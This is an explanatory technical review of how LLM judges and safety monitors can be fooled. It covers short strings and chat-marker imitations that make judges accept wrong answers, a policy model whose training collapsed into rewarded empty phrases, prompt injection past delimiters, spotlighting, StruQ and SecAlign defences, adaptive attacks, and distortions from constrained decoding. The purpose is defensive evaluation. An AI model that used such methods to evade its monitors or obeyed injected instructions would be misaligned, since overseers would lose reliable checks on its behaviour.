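A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the weights be (3, 1) for "No" and (1, 2) for "Yes", with b = 0. The judge reads a wrong answer to a maths problem, and its hidden state is (2, 1):

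- z<sub>No</sub> = 3×2 + 1×1 = 7
- z<sub>Yes</sub> = 1×2 + 2×1 = 4
- F = 7 − 4 = 3, so the judge rejects the answer.

Now someone adds a phrase that changes the hidden state to (1, 3). The scores become 6 and 7, F falls to −1, and the judge accepts the same wrong answer. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + e<sup>F</sup>), so it rises from about 5% to 73%.

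When F = 3, any text that lowers F by more than 3 flips the verdict, whether the shift comes from an order or a comma. The size of F is also useful to a developer, because a rejection with F = 0.1 is much easier to overturn than one with F = 3, even though the printed verdicts are identical.

Many reliable classifiers end with a similar sum, so the linear step is not itself the flaw. The hard part is how the earlier layers turn text into h. Li, Wu and Liu found that the shifts produced by successful attacks tended to point away from "No". But they had selected attacks that changed "No" to "Yes", and by the formula every such attack must lower the gap. They accept that the finding does not establish a cause.

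### Judges that accept an empty answer

The clearest cases of wording that changes a verdict without giving an instruction come from judges that mark answers against a reference solution. Developers use these judges to train other models, giving a reward for each "Yes". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when such a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing only short phrases that typically introduce a solution, and the judge was answering "Yes" to them.

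They then tested ten such responses on 12 judges and five sets of questions. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were generic openings in several languages. None contained an answer, so the judge should have rejected them all. These are the shares that five general-purpose models accepted:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
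| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All five models are now old. The paper calls these acceptances false positives because "Yes" is the positive answer, but the equivalent mistake for a security monitor is a false negative.

Li, Wu and Liu replaced the hand-picked responses with an automatic search for short strings that a language model might plausibly write. They tested six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and four specialised ones, on three sets of maths problems (AIME, MATH and GSM8K) and one set covering many subjects. In one test the string replaced the whole answer, and in another it followed a wrong answer. The figures below are averages over the four sets. A question counts as a failure if any of the strings worked on it.

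| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 86.3% | 58.1% |

The first column overstates the danger from any one attempt. An attacker would need to try hundreds of strings to reach those rates, and the median string worked on 30.3% of the questions. The second column is closer to what an email monitor faces, because a hostile email has to contain its request. Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers.

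Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat. When the researchers excluded strings with such markers or with words like "answer" and "yes", the success rate of a separate set of replacement strings fell from 30.4% to 1.4% against Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% against Qwen3-30B. A single everyday word of agreement, followed by a comma, made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the questions. A program can strip out a fixed list of markers, much as a LangSec recogniser would reject them, but it can't strip out ordinary words without damaging legitimate text.

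### Commands compared with content

The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) compares attacks that command a judge with attacks that work through content. One content attack strings together rare and complicated words, and the other uses misleading context. Each figure below comes from 200 attempts and has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points.

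| Judge | Plain command | Rare words | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% |

Both content attacks also include a command, so the table shows how surrounding text changes the effect of a command, not how well content works alone. Rare words made the attack less successful on every judge, while misleading context made it clearly more successful on three of the five. The models are also old, especially GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Zhou and colleagues' wrappers are better evidence of what wording can do without any instruction.

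### What defences learn from their training examples

If most attacks in the training data contain certain words, a classifier trained on it can score well by reacting to those words, regardless of what the writer meant. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the false alarms this causes in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They tested five classifier monitors on ordinary harmless prompts, then on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and then on the same 113 with those words removed.

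| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | With attack words | Attack words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's headline result is that a single such word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which contain different prompts. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and there the words account for about 30 percentage points for ProtectAI-v2, 11 for LakeraGuard and less for the others. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half of these prompts, which must be due to something else about them, perhaps their subject.

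The position of text in a prompt can also affect the verdict. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested models trained to resist injection by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% before the training. Attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt, so the model had learned to treat late text as suspect. An email monitor with the same bias would have trouble with long threads.

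### What retraining, rewording and committees achieved

Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, by retraining it on 160,000 ordinary marking examples and 20,000 answers that were cut to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained model, Master-RM-7B, accepted an average of 0.1% of the empty responses and agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty responses before retraining, and a version trained on only the ordinary examples accepted 1.1%. The shortened answers mattered more in the worst case, where adding them cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

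Li, Wu and Liu later used a search to find strings that Master-RM accepted in place of 2% to 10% of wrong responses, depending on the question set. None of the strings worked when added to a wrong answer instead of replacing it.

They also retrained judges on the strings their search had found. On strings discovered with other model families, Qwen3-30B's rate of wrong acceptances fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. The same method did not help Omni-Judge, whose rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%, because one type of string dominated its training examples. Giving nine types of string equal weight brought the rate down to 10.0%. A second search with a different random seed produced 3,954 new strings. For 10.3% of the questions, at least one of these strings made the retrained Qwen3-30B accept a wrong answer. Part of the rise from 0.4% may come from trying more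 strings, but retraining will probably still leave some weaknesses that a fresh search can find.

The retrained judge also worked better for training other models. With the original Qwen3-30B as judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH produced at least 200 wrongly rewarded answers, while none did with the retrained judge.

Testers can also compare a monitor's verdicts on reworded copies of the same text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried this with six moderation models. Among replies that a model had confidently called unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that it called safe. Fewer than 1% of the replies it had confidently called safe had a rewording that it called unsafe. The 36% to 75% range is probably imprecise, since round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that few replies were confidently called unsafe.

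They then trained each model to give all the copies a similar score. Using the average score as the target made the verdicts more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed the scores towards "safe". A more cautious target reduced the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, and accuracy improved for five of the six models. The benefit did not carry over fully to unfamiliar styles such as legal language, where Granite Guardian flipped on 26.9% of the replies it had confidently called safe, up from 18.9% before training. Pinneri and Louizos used rewording for training and measurement, so their results do not show how well rewording would work as a live check on incoming email.

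In Maloyan's tests, committees of different models reduced attack success the most. An adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma-3-4B 73.8% of the time. A filter that looks for commands reduced this to 63.7%, while majority votes among three, five and seven models reduced it to 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%. Committees drawn from a single model family helped much less.

Voting helps only under certain conditions. If three judges each miss 30% of attacks independently, the majority misses

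3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

But if each misses 60%, the same calculation gives 64.8%, which is worse than a single judge. Maloyan acknowledges that the open models in these tests missed too many attacks for the usual theorem about voting to apply. He suggests that the committees worked because an attack tailored to one model only partly transfers to others. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the course description that fooled Llama Guard 4 hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. An attacker who can test messages against the whole committee would probably do better. Seven models also need about seven times as much computation as one.

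Having a single model reason and vote several times is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and vote over five attempts, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### A test with matched pairs

A developer can measure sensitivity to wording with pairs of inputs that have the same meaning and different forms.

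1. Collect attacks and harmless emails typical of the monitor's work, and record its verdict on each. If the model's scores are available, record the gap as well.

2. Submit every original at least three times without changing it, to find the noise floor. This can be high. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical input.

3. Make altered copies that contain no instruction to the monitor. Fixed text before or after an unchanged email is the safest choice, because nobody can dispute that the original content is still there. Keep changes of tone separate from added claims. For rewordings, have a person check that the meaning is the same. Pinneri and Louizos illustrate the problem with two refusals that scored 0.98 and 0.41 for safety, but only the second implies that the conversation was unsafe, so they are not quite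 equivalent.

4. Add common attack words to some of the harmless emails, and neutral technical words to matching copies. If only the attack words cause false alarms, the monitor is reacting to vocabulary.

5. Report the flip rate for each type of change, separately for attacks and harmless emails, alongside the noise floor. Give the worst result as well as the average, and count changes in both directions.

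6. Repeat this test along with the injection tests whenever the monitor's instructions change. In the same study of policy wording, moving the exceptions in a policy to the front, with no change in content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise floor.

The flip rate should appear next to the false-negative rate, because the flip rate leaves out harmful replies the monitor missed from the start, and the false-negative rate doesn't show how many verdicts changed. GPT-4o-mini flagged 291 of Zhou and colleagues' 300 harmful replies, a false-negative rate of 3%. With the token refusal added, it passed 58 of those 291 as safe and caught 2 of the 9 it had missed. The flip rate was 58 / 291 = 19.9%, and the false-negative rate rose to (9 + 58 − 2) / 300 = 21.7%.

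## Marking off untrusted text with delimiters and training the model to respect them

An LLM judge receives an email in the same sequence of tokens as its own instructions. Developers can try to separate the two by marking where the email begins and ends and training the model to treat everything between the marks as material to judge. Parameterised queries solved a similar problem for databases, and several defences for language models imitate them, but only part of that solution carries over.

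### Why parameterised queries work

When a library's website uses a parameterised query, it gives the database the command and the visitor's text separately:

1. The website sends a template, such as `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`.
2. The database parses the template and works out its structure. The question mark stands for one missing value.
3. The website supplies "O'Brien" as that value.
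4. The database compares the value with the author of each book.

The parser never reads the visitor's text, so no choice of characters can turn that text into a command. If someone types a database command into the search box, the database looks for an author with that name and finds nothing. Unlike Hansen and Patterson's SQL sublanguages, this method doesn't need a grammar for the finished query.

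*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) places SQL injection in a longer history of systems that sent commands and data over one channel. Early telephone exchanges treated a 2600 Hz tone as a sign that the caller had hung up, and people made free calls by playing the tone into the handset. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the same tone. Telephone companies eventually fixed the flaw by moving the control signals to a separate channel from the voices.

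A delimiter in a prompt travels in the same sequence as the text it marks off, so the text may be able to imitate it. Software can prevent the imitation, but the model may still follow an instruction inside the boundary, because it runs the same computation on the text inside as on the text outside. Only training can make that less likely, and training can't guarantee that it won't happen. A developer therefore needs to know both whether an attacker can forge the boundary and how often the model follows instructions inside an intact one.

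### Quotation marks and random markers

In 2023, an online course that OpenAI helped to produce recommended delimiters for avoiding prompt injection. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) objected that an attacker could include the closing delimiter in the text. He acknowledged that an application could strip out delimiters or pick random ones, but he then got past the course's delimiters with text that contained none. The text made the requested summary look finished and then asked for something else.

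Fixed marks also do little in tests. Chen, Piet and colleagues put the data inside quotation marks and attacked the small model Llama-7B with their strongest handwritten attack. The attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 85%. A warning in the prompt brought it to 83%, and repeating the developer's instruction after the data brought it to 39%.

Random markers do solve the forgery problem. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that a marker of k characters, each drawn from a set of N, has N<sup>k</sup> possible values. With five characters and the 94 visible symbols on a standard keyboard, there are

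94⁵ = 7,339,040,224

possible markers. If the application picks a new one for every email, an attacker who sends a million emails has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of ever guessing correctly.

Suppose an LLM judge receives an email between two copies of such a marker. A program has confirmed that the marker does not appear in the email itself, so the boundary is sound. But the email asks the judge to report it as safe. Let g be the chance that the attacker guesses the marker, and r the chance that the judge follows an instruction inside an intact boundary. Even if every correct guess leads to a successful attack, the overall chance of success is

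g + (1 − g) × r

If r is 20%, the result is 20.00000001%. A longer marker would change only the last digit. The developer has to reduce r, and the marker helps with that only if the model has learned to treat marked text differently.

The judge can also see the marker, so hostile text could refer to the marker without containing it, as it could with the secret in known-answer detection.

### Marking or encoding the whole text

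Hines and colleagues use "spotlighting" to mean delimiters and two stronger methods. One puts a special character between the words of the untrusted text. The other converts the text to base64, a standard encoding that capable models can decode. In both cases, the prompt describes the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in that text.

Hines and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, marking the words reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well, so they recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

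An attacker who knows the method can sometimes avoid the marks. If the application marks only the spaces, text without spaces stays unmarked, so Hines and colleagues suggest random marks in random places. They also warn against simple ciphers that replace each letter with another, because an attacker can write text that the cipher turns into a readable instruction.

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, and concludes that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction. If so, spotlighting protects an assistant by making the instruction harder to read, not by making the boundary clearer. That would be a drawback for a monitor, which has to recognise the instruction. Breaking up tokens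 also disrupted most of the normal work of the judges that Li, Xu and colleagues tested.

The low attack rates also depend on attackers not adapting to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences, including spotlighting. They tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for assistants that use software tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automatic search designed to beat the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. By their description, they tested the delimiter version, which Hines and colleagues themselves advise against, so the result is weaker evidence about marking every word or encoding the text.

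### Reserved tokens and a filter

StruQ imitates parameterised queries more closely. The application supplies the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A program called the front end then joins them with reserved tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that serve only as delimiters.

Before joining the inputs, the front end deletes any characters in the data that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can create another. If the marker were "END", removing it once from "EENDND" would leave "END". LangSec recommends this kind of check, since a program can confirm for any input that no reserved token remains. An attacker can't forge the boundary unless the front end has a bug.

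The training is meant to make the model respect that boundary. Chen, Piet and colleagues started with models that could continue text but had not yet learned to follow instructions. They left half the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added an instruction from another example to the data, sometimes after a fake answer and fake delimiters. The correct response always answered the developer's instruction.

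They tested StruQ on two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the exact delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Slightly altered delimiters (worst case) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Another language model rewrites the attack | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
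| Search using the model's internal calculations | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The filter stops exact copies of the delimiters but misses most altered ones, so the low rates in the second row come from training. The two automatic attacks succeeded even though the filter was working, so the models followed instructions that sat between intact delimiters. The last attack requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

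Nasr and colleagues later attacked StruQ using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its attacks by trial and error, and succeeded in every case they tested. Most of their successful attacks on defences of this type used ordinary text to imitate a system message. The attacker did not need the real reserved token if the model treated the imitation as authoritative.

### Training the model to prefer the right answer

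Sizhe Chen led *StruQ* and two successors. One of them, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), argues that StruQ's training is incomplete because it makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model the wrong one. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V<sup>L</sup> different answers of length L, so making one more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants.

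SecAlign therefore trains on an attacked input together with two answers. One answers the developer's instruction and the other answers the injected instruction. Let A be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the right answer, compared with the model before training, and B the same factor for the wrong answer. Training tries to reduce

L = −log σ(β(log A − log B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) and β is a constant, set to 0.1. At the start A = B = 1, so L = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training makes the right answer twice as likely and the wrong answer a thousand times less likely, L falls to about 0.38. Most of that fall comes from the wrong answer, which StruQ's training does not target directly.

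Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the methods on two models that had already learned to follow instructions. These are the success rates of the strongest automatic attack:

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

This was a large improvement, but the method worked poorly on a larger model with harder tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to Llama-3.3-70B. The share of AgentDojo tasks that the model completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The method had always put injected instructions at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's own request. Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar bias against late text in a model trained with StruQ.

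Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data. It also uses the model's own answers from before the training as examples, so the model does not have to learn a new writing style as well. The trained model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% before the training.

It resisted stronger attacks much less well. In a separate test, where the attacker tried to make the model print one word, a search using the model's internal calculations succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues attacked the 2025 release on AgentDojo with a search adapted to the defence, and raised the success rate from 2% to 96% without using the model's internal calculations. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

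### Separating instructions and data outside the text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding before processing it. A word normally has the same embedding whether it appears in the developer's instruction or in an email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a token a different embedding when it is data. The application marks which tokens are data, and the model splits the numbers in each of their embeddings into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3).

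The application assigns the roles outside the text, so no characters in an email can undo the rotation. This method resembles the telephone companies' separate channel more closely than any delimiter does. But the model's later layers still combine information from both kinds of token, and the model must be trained to interpret the rotation.

Zverev and colleagues trained several models on ordinary examples without attacks, to isolate the effect of the new design. The comparison models had special delimiters and a prompt that explained which text was data. The rotation reduced the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of fixed attacks and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. But the models received an unforgeable label on every token and still followed more than a quarter of the injected instructions in the harder test.

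*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses digital signatures instead. The application labels each segment of the prompt with its type and how far to trust it, then signs the segment and its labels with a private key. A gateway checks all the signatures before the prompt reaches the model, and rejects the whole prompt if any are invalid. Someone without the key cannot create a segment labelled as trusted or change the label on an existing one. This is most useful when segments pass through several systems before they reach the model. If one program assembles the whole prompt, a filter or a random marker can prevent forgery more simply.

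The application signs hostile emails too, with the label "untrusted", so a valid signature does not mean that a segment is harmless. The model still has to act on the label. Current models are not trained to do this, so Peh added written instructions to treat untrusted segments only as data.

Peh tested the method on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using them as LLM judges to rate restaurant reviews. Some of the reviews contained an instruction to give a particular rating. Of 300 attacks, 260 succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with the signed segments and the written instructions.

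Peh introduced the segments and the instructions together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The signatures cannot explain the drop, because these attacks did not try to forge a segment. A separate test included only one forged segment, which the gateway rejected. If the 300 attempts had been independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. They were less informative than 300 independent attempts, because Peh ran the same test three times on each model with one style of attack. Peh describes the results as a proof of concept and did not try attacks adapted to the defence.

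### How well commercial models resist

Commercial developers also train their models to give outside text less authority than the user's instructions. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared several of these models with their own. The most recent were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which have since been superseded. These are the success rates of fixed attacks:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
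|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: misuse a software tool | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| InjecAgent: misuse a software tool | 53.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| AlpacaFarm: print one particular word | 95.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| SEP: carry out a varied extra task | 99.7% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

The commercial models resisted nearly all attempts to make them misuse a tool, but they often carried out the extra tasks in SEP. AlpacaFarm and SEP both used six styles of attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The main difference is that the request in AlpacaFarm is always for the same word, while each of SEP's roughly 9,100 examples has a different request. The commercial models may have learned to resist familiar or obviously suspicious requests without learning to ignore instructions in data generally.

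SEP is probably the more relevant test for a monitor, because a request to print the word "safe" doesn't involve a tool and looks harmless on its own. A model with an excellent score on AgentDojo therefore may not resist injected instructions when it acts as a judge. The comparison between models is also rough, because the commercial services may include defences outside the model, and they received the untrusted text in a different way.

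These figures don't show how well the leading models of December 2026 resist injection, especially under adaptive attack. Someone choosing one of these models can check its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, for injection rates. It helps to know whether the testers adapted their attacks, how many attempts they made, and whether other safeguards were switched on. A rate measured for an assistant still has to be measured again for a monitor, because a monitor needs to respond differently to a hostile instruction.

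### Why a monitor cannot just ignore instructions

A monitor has to understand an injected instruction well enough to report it, without obeying it. Ignoring the instruction is enough for an assistant, but a monitor that does the same may report that an email containing it is safe.

This makes SecAlign's training a poor fit for a monitor's task. Meta-SecAlign gets the right answer for each training example by giving the model the data without the injected instruction. Suppose a developer applies this method to the question "Does this email contain an instruction aimed at an AI system?"

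1. The developer takes a harmless email about a meeting. The model answers "No".
2. The developer adds an instruction aimed at an AI system.
3. The method keeps "No" as the right answer for the altered email, although the correct answer is now "Yes".

The monitor would learn to miss attacks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained on a general collection of tasks instead, and their results suggest that a model trained this way can still recognize instructions. They asked models to rewrite sentences containing commands without carrying the commands out. Meta-SecAlign-70B did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. This is encouraging for monitors, but rewriting a command is easier than deciding whether it is hostile, and the model still failed about a fifth of the time.

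A developer can adapt the training by replacing the automatic answers with correct verdicts. For an email that asks the monitor to report it as safe, the preferred answer would be "unsafe" and the rejected answer "safe". The training would also need harmless emails that contain commands, such as a colleague's request for the minutes, so that the monitor doesn't learn to flag every command.

Preference training might have less of an advantage for a monitor than for an assistant. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues note that when a model has only a few possible answers, making the right one more likely is almost the same as making the wrong one less likely. A monitor can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so ordinary training on correct verdicts may work nearly as well. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

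A more radical option is to use a model that never learned to follow instructions. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, trained three small models to do nothing except summarise product reviews. They then attacked the models with a collection of automatically combined prompts:

| Model | Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | Average attack success |
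|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, which follows instructions | 0.88 | 100% |

The single-task models were much harder to hijack, but not immune. Suri and McCrae suggest that these models had learned to follow commands to some extent from the tutorials and other web text in their original training. The models that wrote better summaries were also easier to attack. GPT-3.5's quality score is probably too high, because it also wrote the reference summaries.

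If these results extend to monitors, a model trained only to give verdicts would obey fewer injected instructions but might also understand emails less well. That loss could matter, because in Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, the text classifiers missed far more attacks than the LLM judge did.

Whichever method a developer chooses, the test should distinguish a monitor that obeys an instruction from one that overlooks it. Both will answer "safe" when a hostile email contains an instruction to give that verdict. The developer can tell them apart by using an instruction to print a harmless word instead. A monitor that prints the word needs more training to respect the boundary. One that answers "safe" has probably respected the boundary but failed to report the hostile text inside it, and needs more examples of hostile emails with the correct verdict.

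## Restricting the form of the verdict

A developer can restrict a monitor's output to "safe" or "unsafe". The output is then a language of two strings, which the receiving program can check completely, as LangSec recommends. But the restriction can hide the fact that a monitor obeys instructions in the text it reads. If an email asks the monitor to print a harmless word, a monitor that would have obeyed has to give one of the two verdicts instead, and that verdict looks like any other. The developer should therefore test for obedience with the restriction off.

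### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens a grammar allows at that point, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula equivalent to

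q(z | h) = π(z | h) / α(h) if the grammar allows token z, and 0 if it does not

Here h is the prompt plus the answer so far, π(z | h) is the model's own probability for z, and α(h) is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens.

Suppose an LLM judge must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an email contains an attack. Without the restriction, it might begin its answer in four ways:

| Next token | Model's probability | After constrained decoding |
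|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60 |
| No | 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40 |
| The | 0.20 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 0 |

Now suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.00042 and "No" 0.00028, because it is almost certain to write something else. Dividing both by their total, 0.0007, again gives 60% and 40%. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion as log(1/α), which is 0.36 in the first case and 7.3 in the second, but the verdict doesn't show this difference.

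*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reports a case in which a Mistral model gave the permitted answers a median total probability of about 3.5 in a million. LLM judges can have the same problem when the text they assess contains its own instruction about how to answer, as a hostile email may. A developer with access to the token probabilities should record this total probability, α, and investigate low values. A high α does not prove safety, because an email can also contain an instruction to answer "No", which is a permitted answer.

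Longer answers can be distorted in another way. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that applying the grammar one token at a time can give different results from choosing among the model's complete valid answers. In an invented example, a judge starts with "safe" 60% of the time and "unsafe" 40% of the time. After "unsafe" it always stops. After "safe" it stops only 10% of the time, and otherwise adds a qualification such as "only if nobody acts on it". If the grammar forbids qualifications, the judge answers "safe" 60% of the time. But among the answers that it would have finished in a valid form by itself, the share of "safe" is

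(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 13%

The grammar has kept only the word the judge meant to qualify. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the judge a third option, "unsure", and treating that answer as a block.

### Asking for a format and parsing the reply

Many applications only ask the model for a particular format, then try to parse whatever comes back. A careless parser that searches for "safe" anywhere in the reply will also find it inside "unsafe". A LangSec recogniser would compare the whole reply with the two permitted strings, "safe" and "unsafe", and reject anything else.

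Models also often fail to follow the requested format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models for answers in four formats. Only 55.7% of the replies were valid, and constrained decoding raised this to 92.2%. It may have fallen short of 100% because some replies hit a length limit. A grammar guarantees the form of an answer only if the model finishes it.

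According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's older "JSON mode" ensures valid JSON, a common text format for records, but not that the record has the fields the developer specified. The newer feature, also called Structured Outputs, ensures both. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* adds that this guarantee doesn't apply if the model refuses to answer or something interrupts its reply. The malicious Python packages containing text about weapons of mass destruction were apparently meant to cause such a refusal, so a monitor needs a rule for missing verdicts whichever feature it uses.

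### The LangSec case for checking what models write

The fullest argument for applying LangSec to language models, by Von Hippel and Miyazono, concerns the models' output. It starts from two features that developers use to connect models to other software. Structured outputs let a program read a model's answer, and tool calls let the model run a program, such as a database search. In both cases, the model's text becomes another program's input.

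An attacker who can influence the model may also be able to attack the program that parses its output. A prompt injection could make the model write a malformed record that exploits a bug in the parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono observe that developers usually add features to these parsers as demand arises and run them without isolating them from the main application. If a database tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, a prompt injection can also become an SQL injection. Von Hippel and Miyazono criticise such tools for not first restricting the query to a safe, predefined sublanguage, the remedy Hansen and Patterson proposed for websites in 2005.

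To find out how common the two features are, von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. They also ran what they call an anecdotal survey of five founders of AI start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs or similar specialised languages, one had developed a custom parser, and four expressed security concerns. None let AI change live systems by itself. The traffic figures cover only one company's customers, but they show that the features were in regular use.

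They propose three lines of research:

- **Type contracts** would strictly check a model's output against a specification, which could include conditions on the values as well as the shape of the record.
- **Formal verification** would have AI systems prove that their output, such as generated code, is correct.
- **Sandboxing** would run tools in isolation, for example on a temporary copy of a database.

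The first proposal is the most relevant to a monitor. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest extending it to arbitrary conditions and more powerful grammars, which fits poorly with LangSec's principle that a language should be only as complex as its job requires. A monitor that returns one of two words doesn't need this extension, and its output gives an attacker almost no way to exploit a parser.

Their argument is almost entirely about what a model outputs. They mention an attack that used hidden Unicode characters in configuration files, but don't discuss monitors that judge hostile text. A contract on a monitor's output cannot make an email easier to judge correctly.

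### Counting what an attacker can pass on

Restricting a model's output also limits how much an attacker can send through it to the next program. If the model has k permitted outputs, each answer can carry at most

log₂(k) bits

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this kind of limit to bound what a manipulated model can leak in one message. It depends only on the number of outputs, so it holds even if the attacker controls the model completely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limits are:

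| Permitted output | Number of possible outputs | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" or "unsafe" | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
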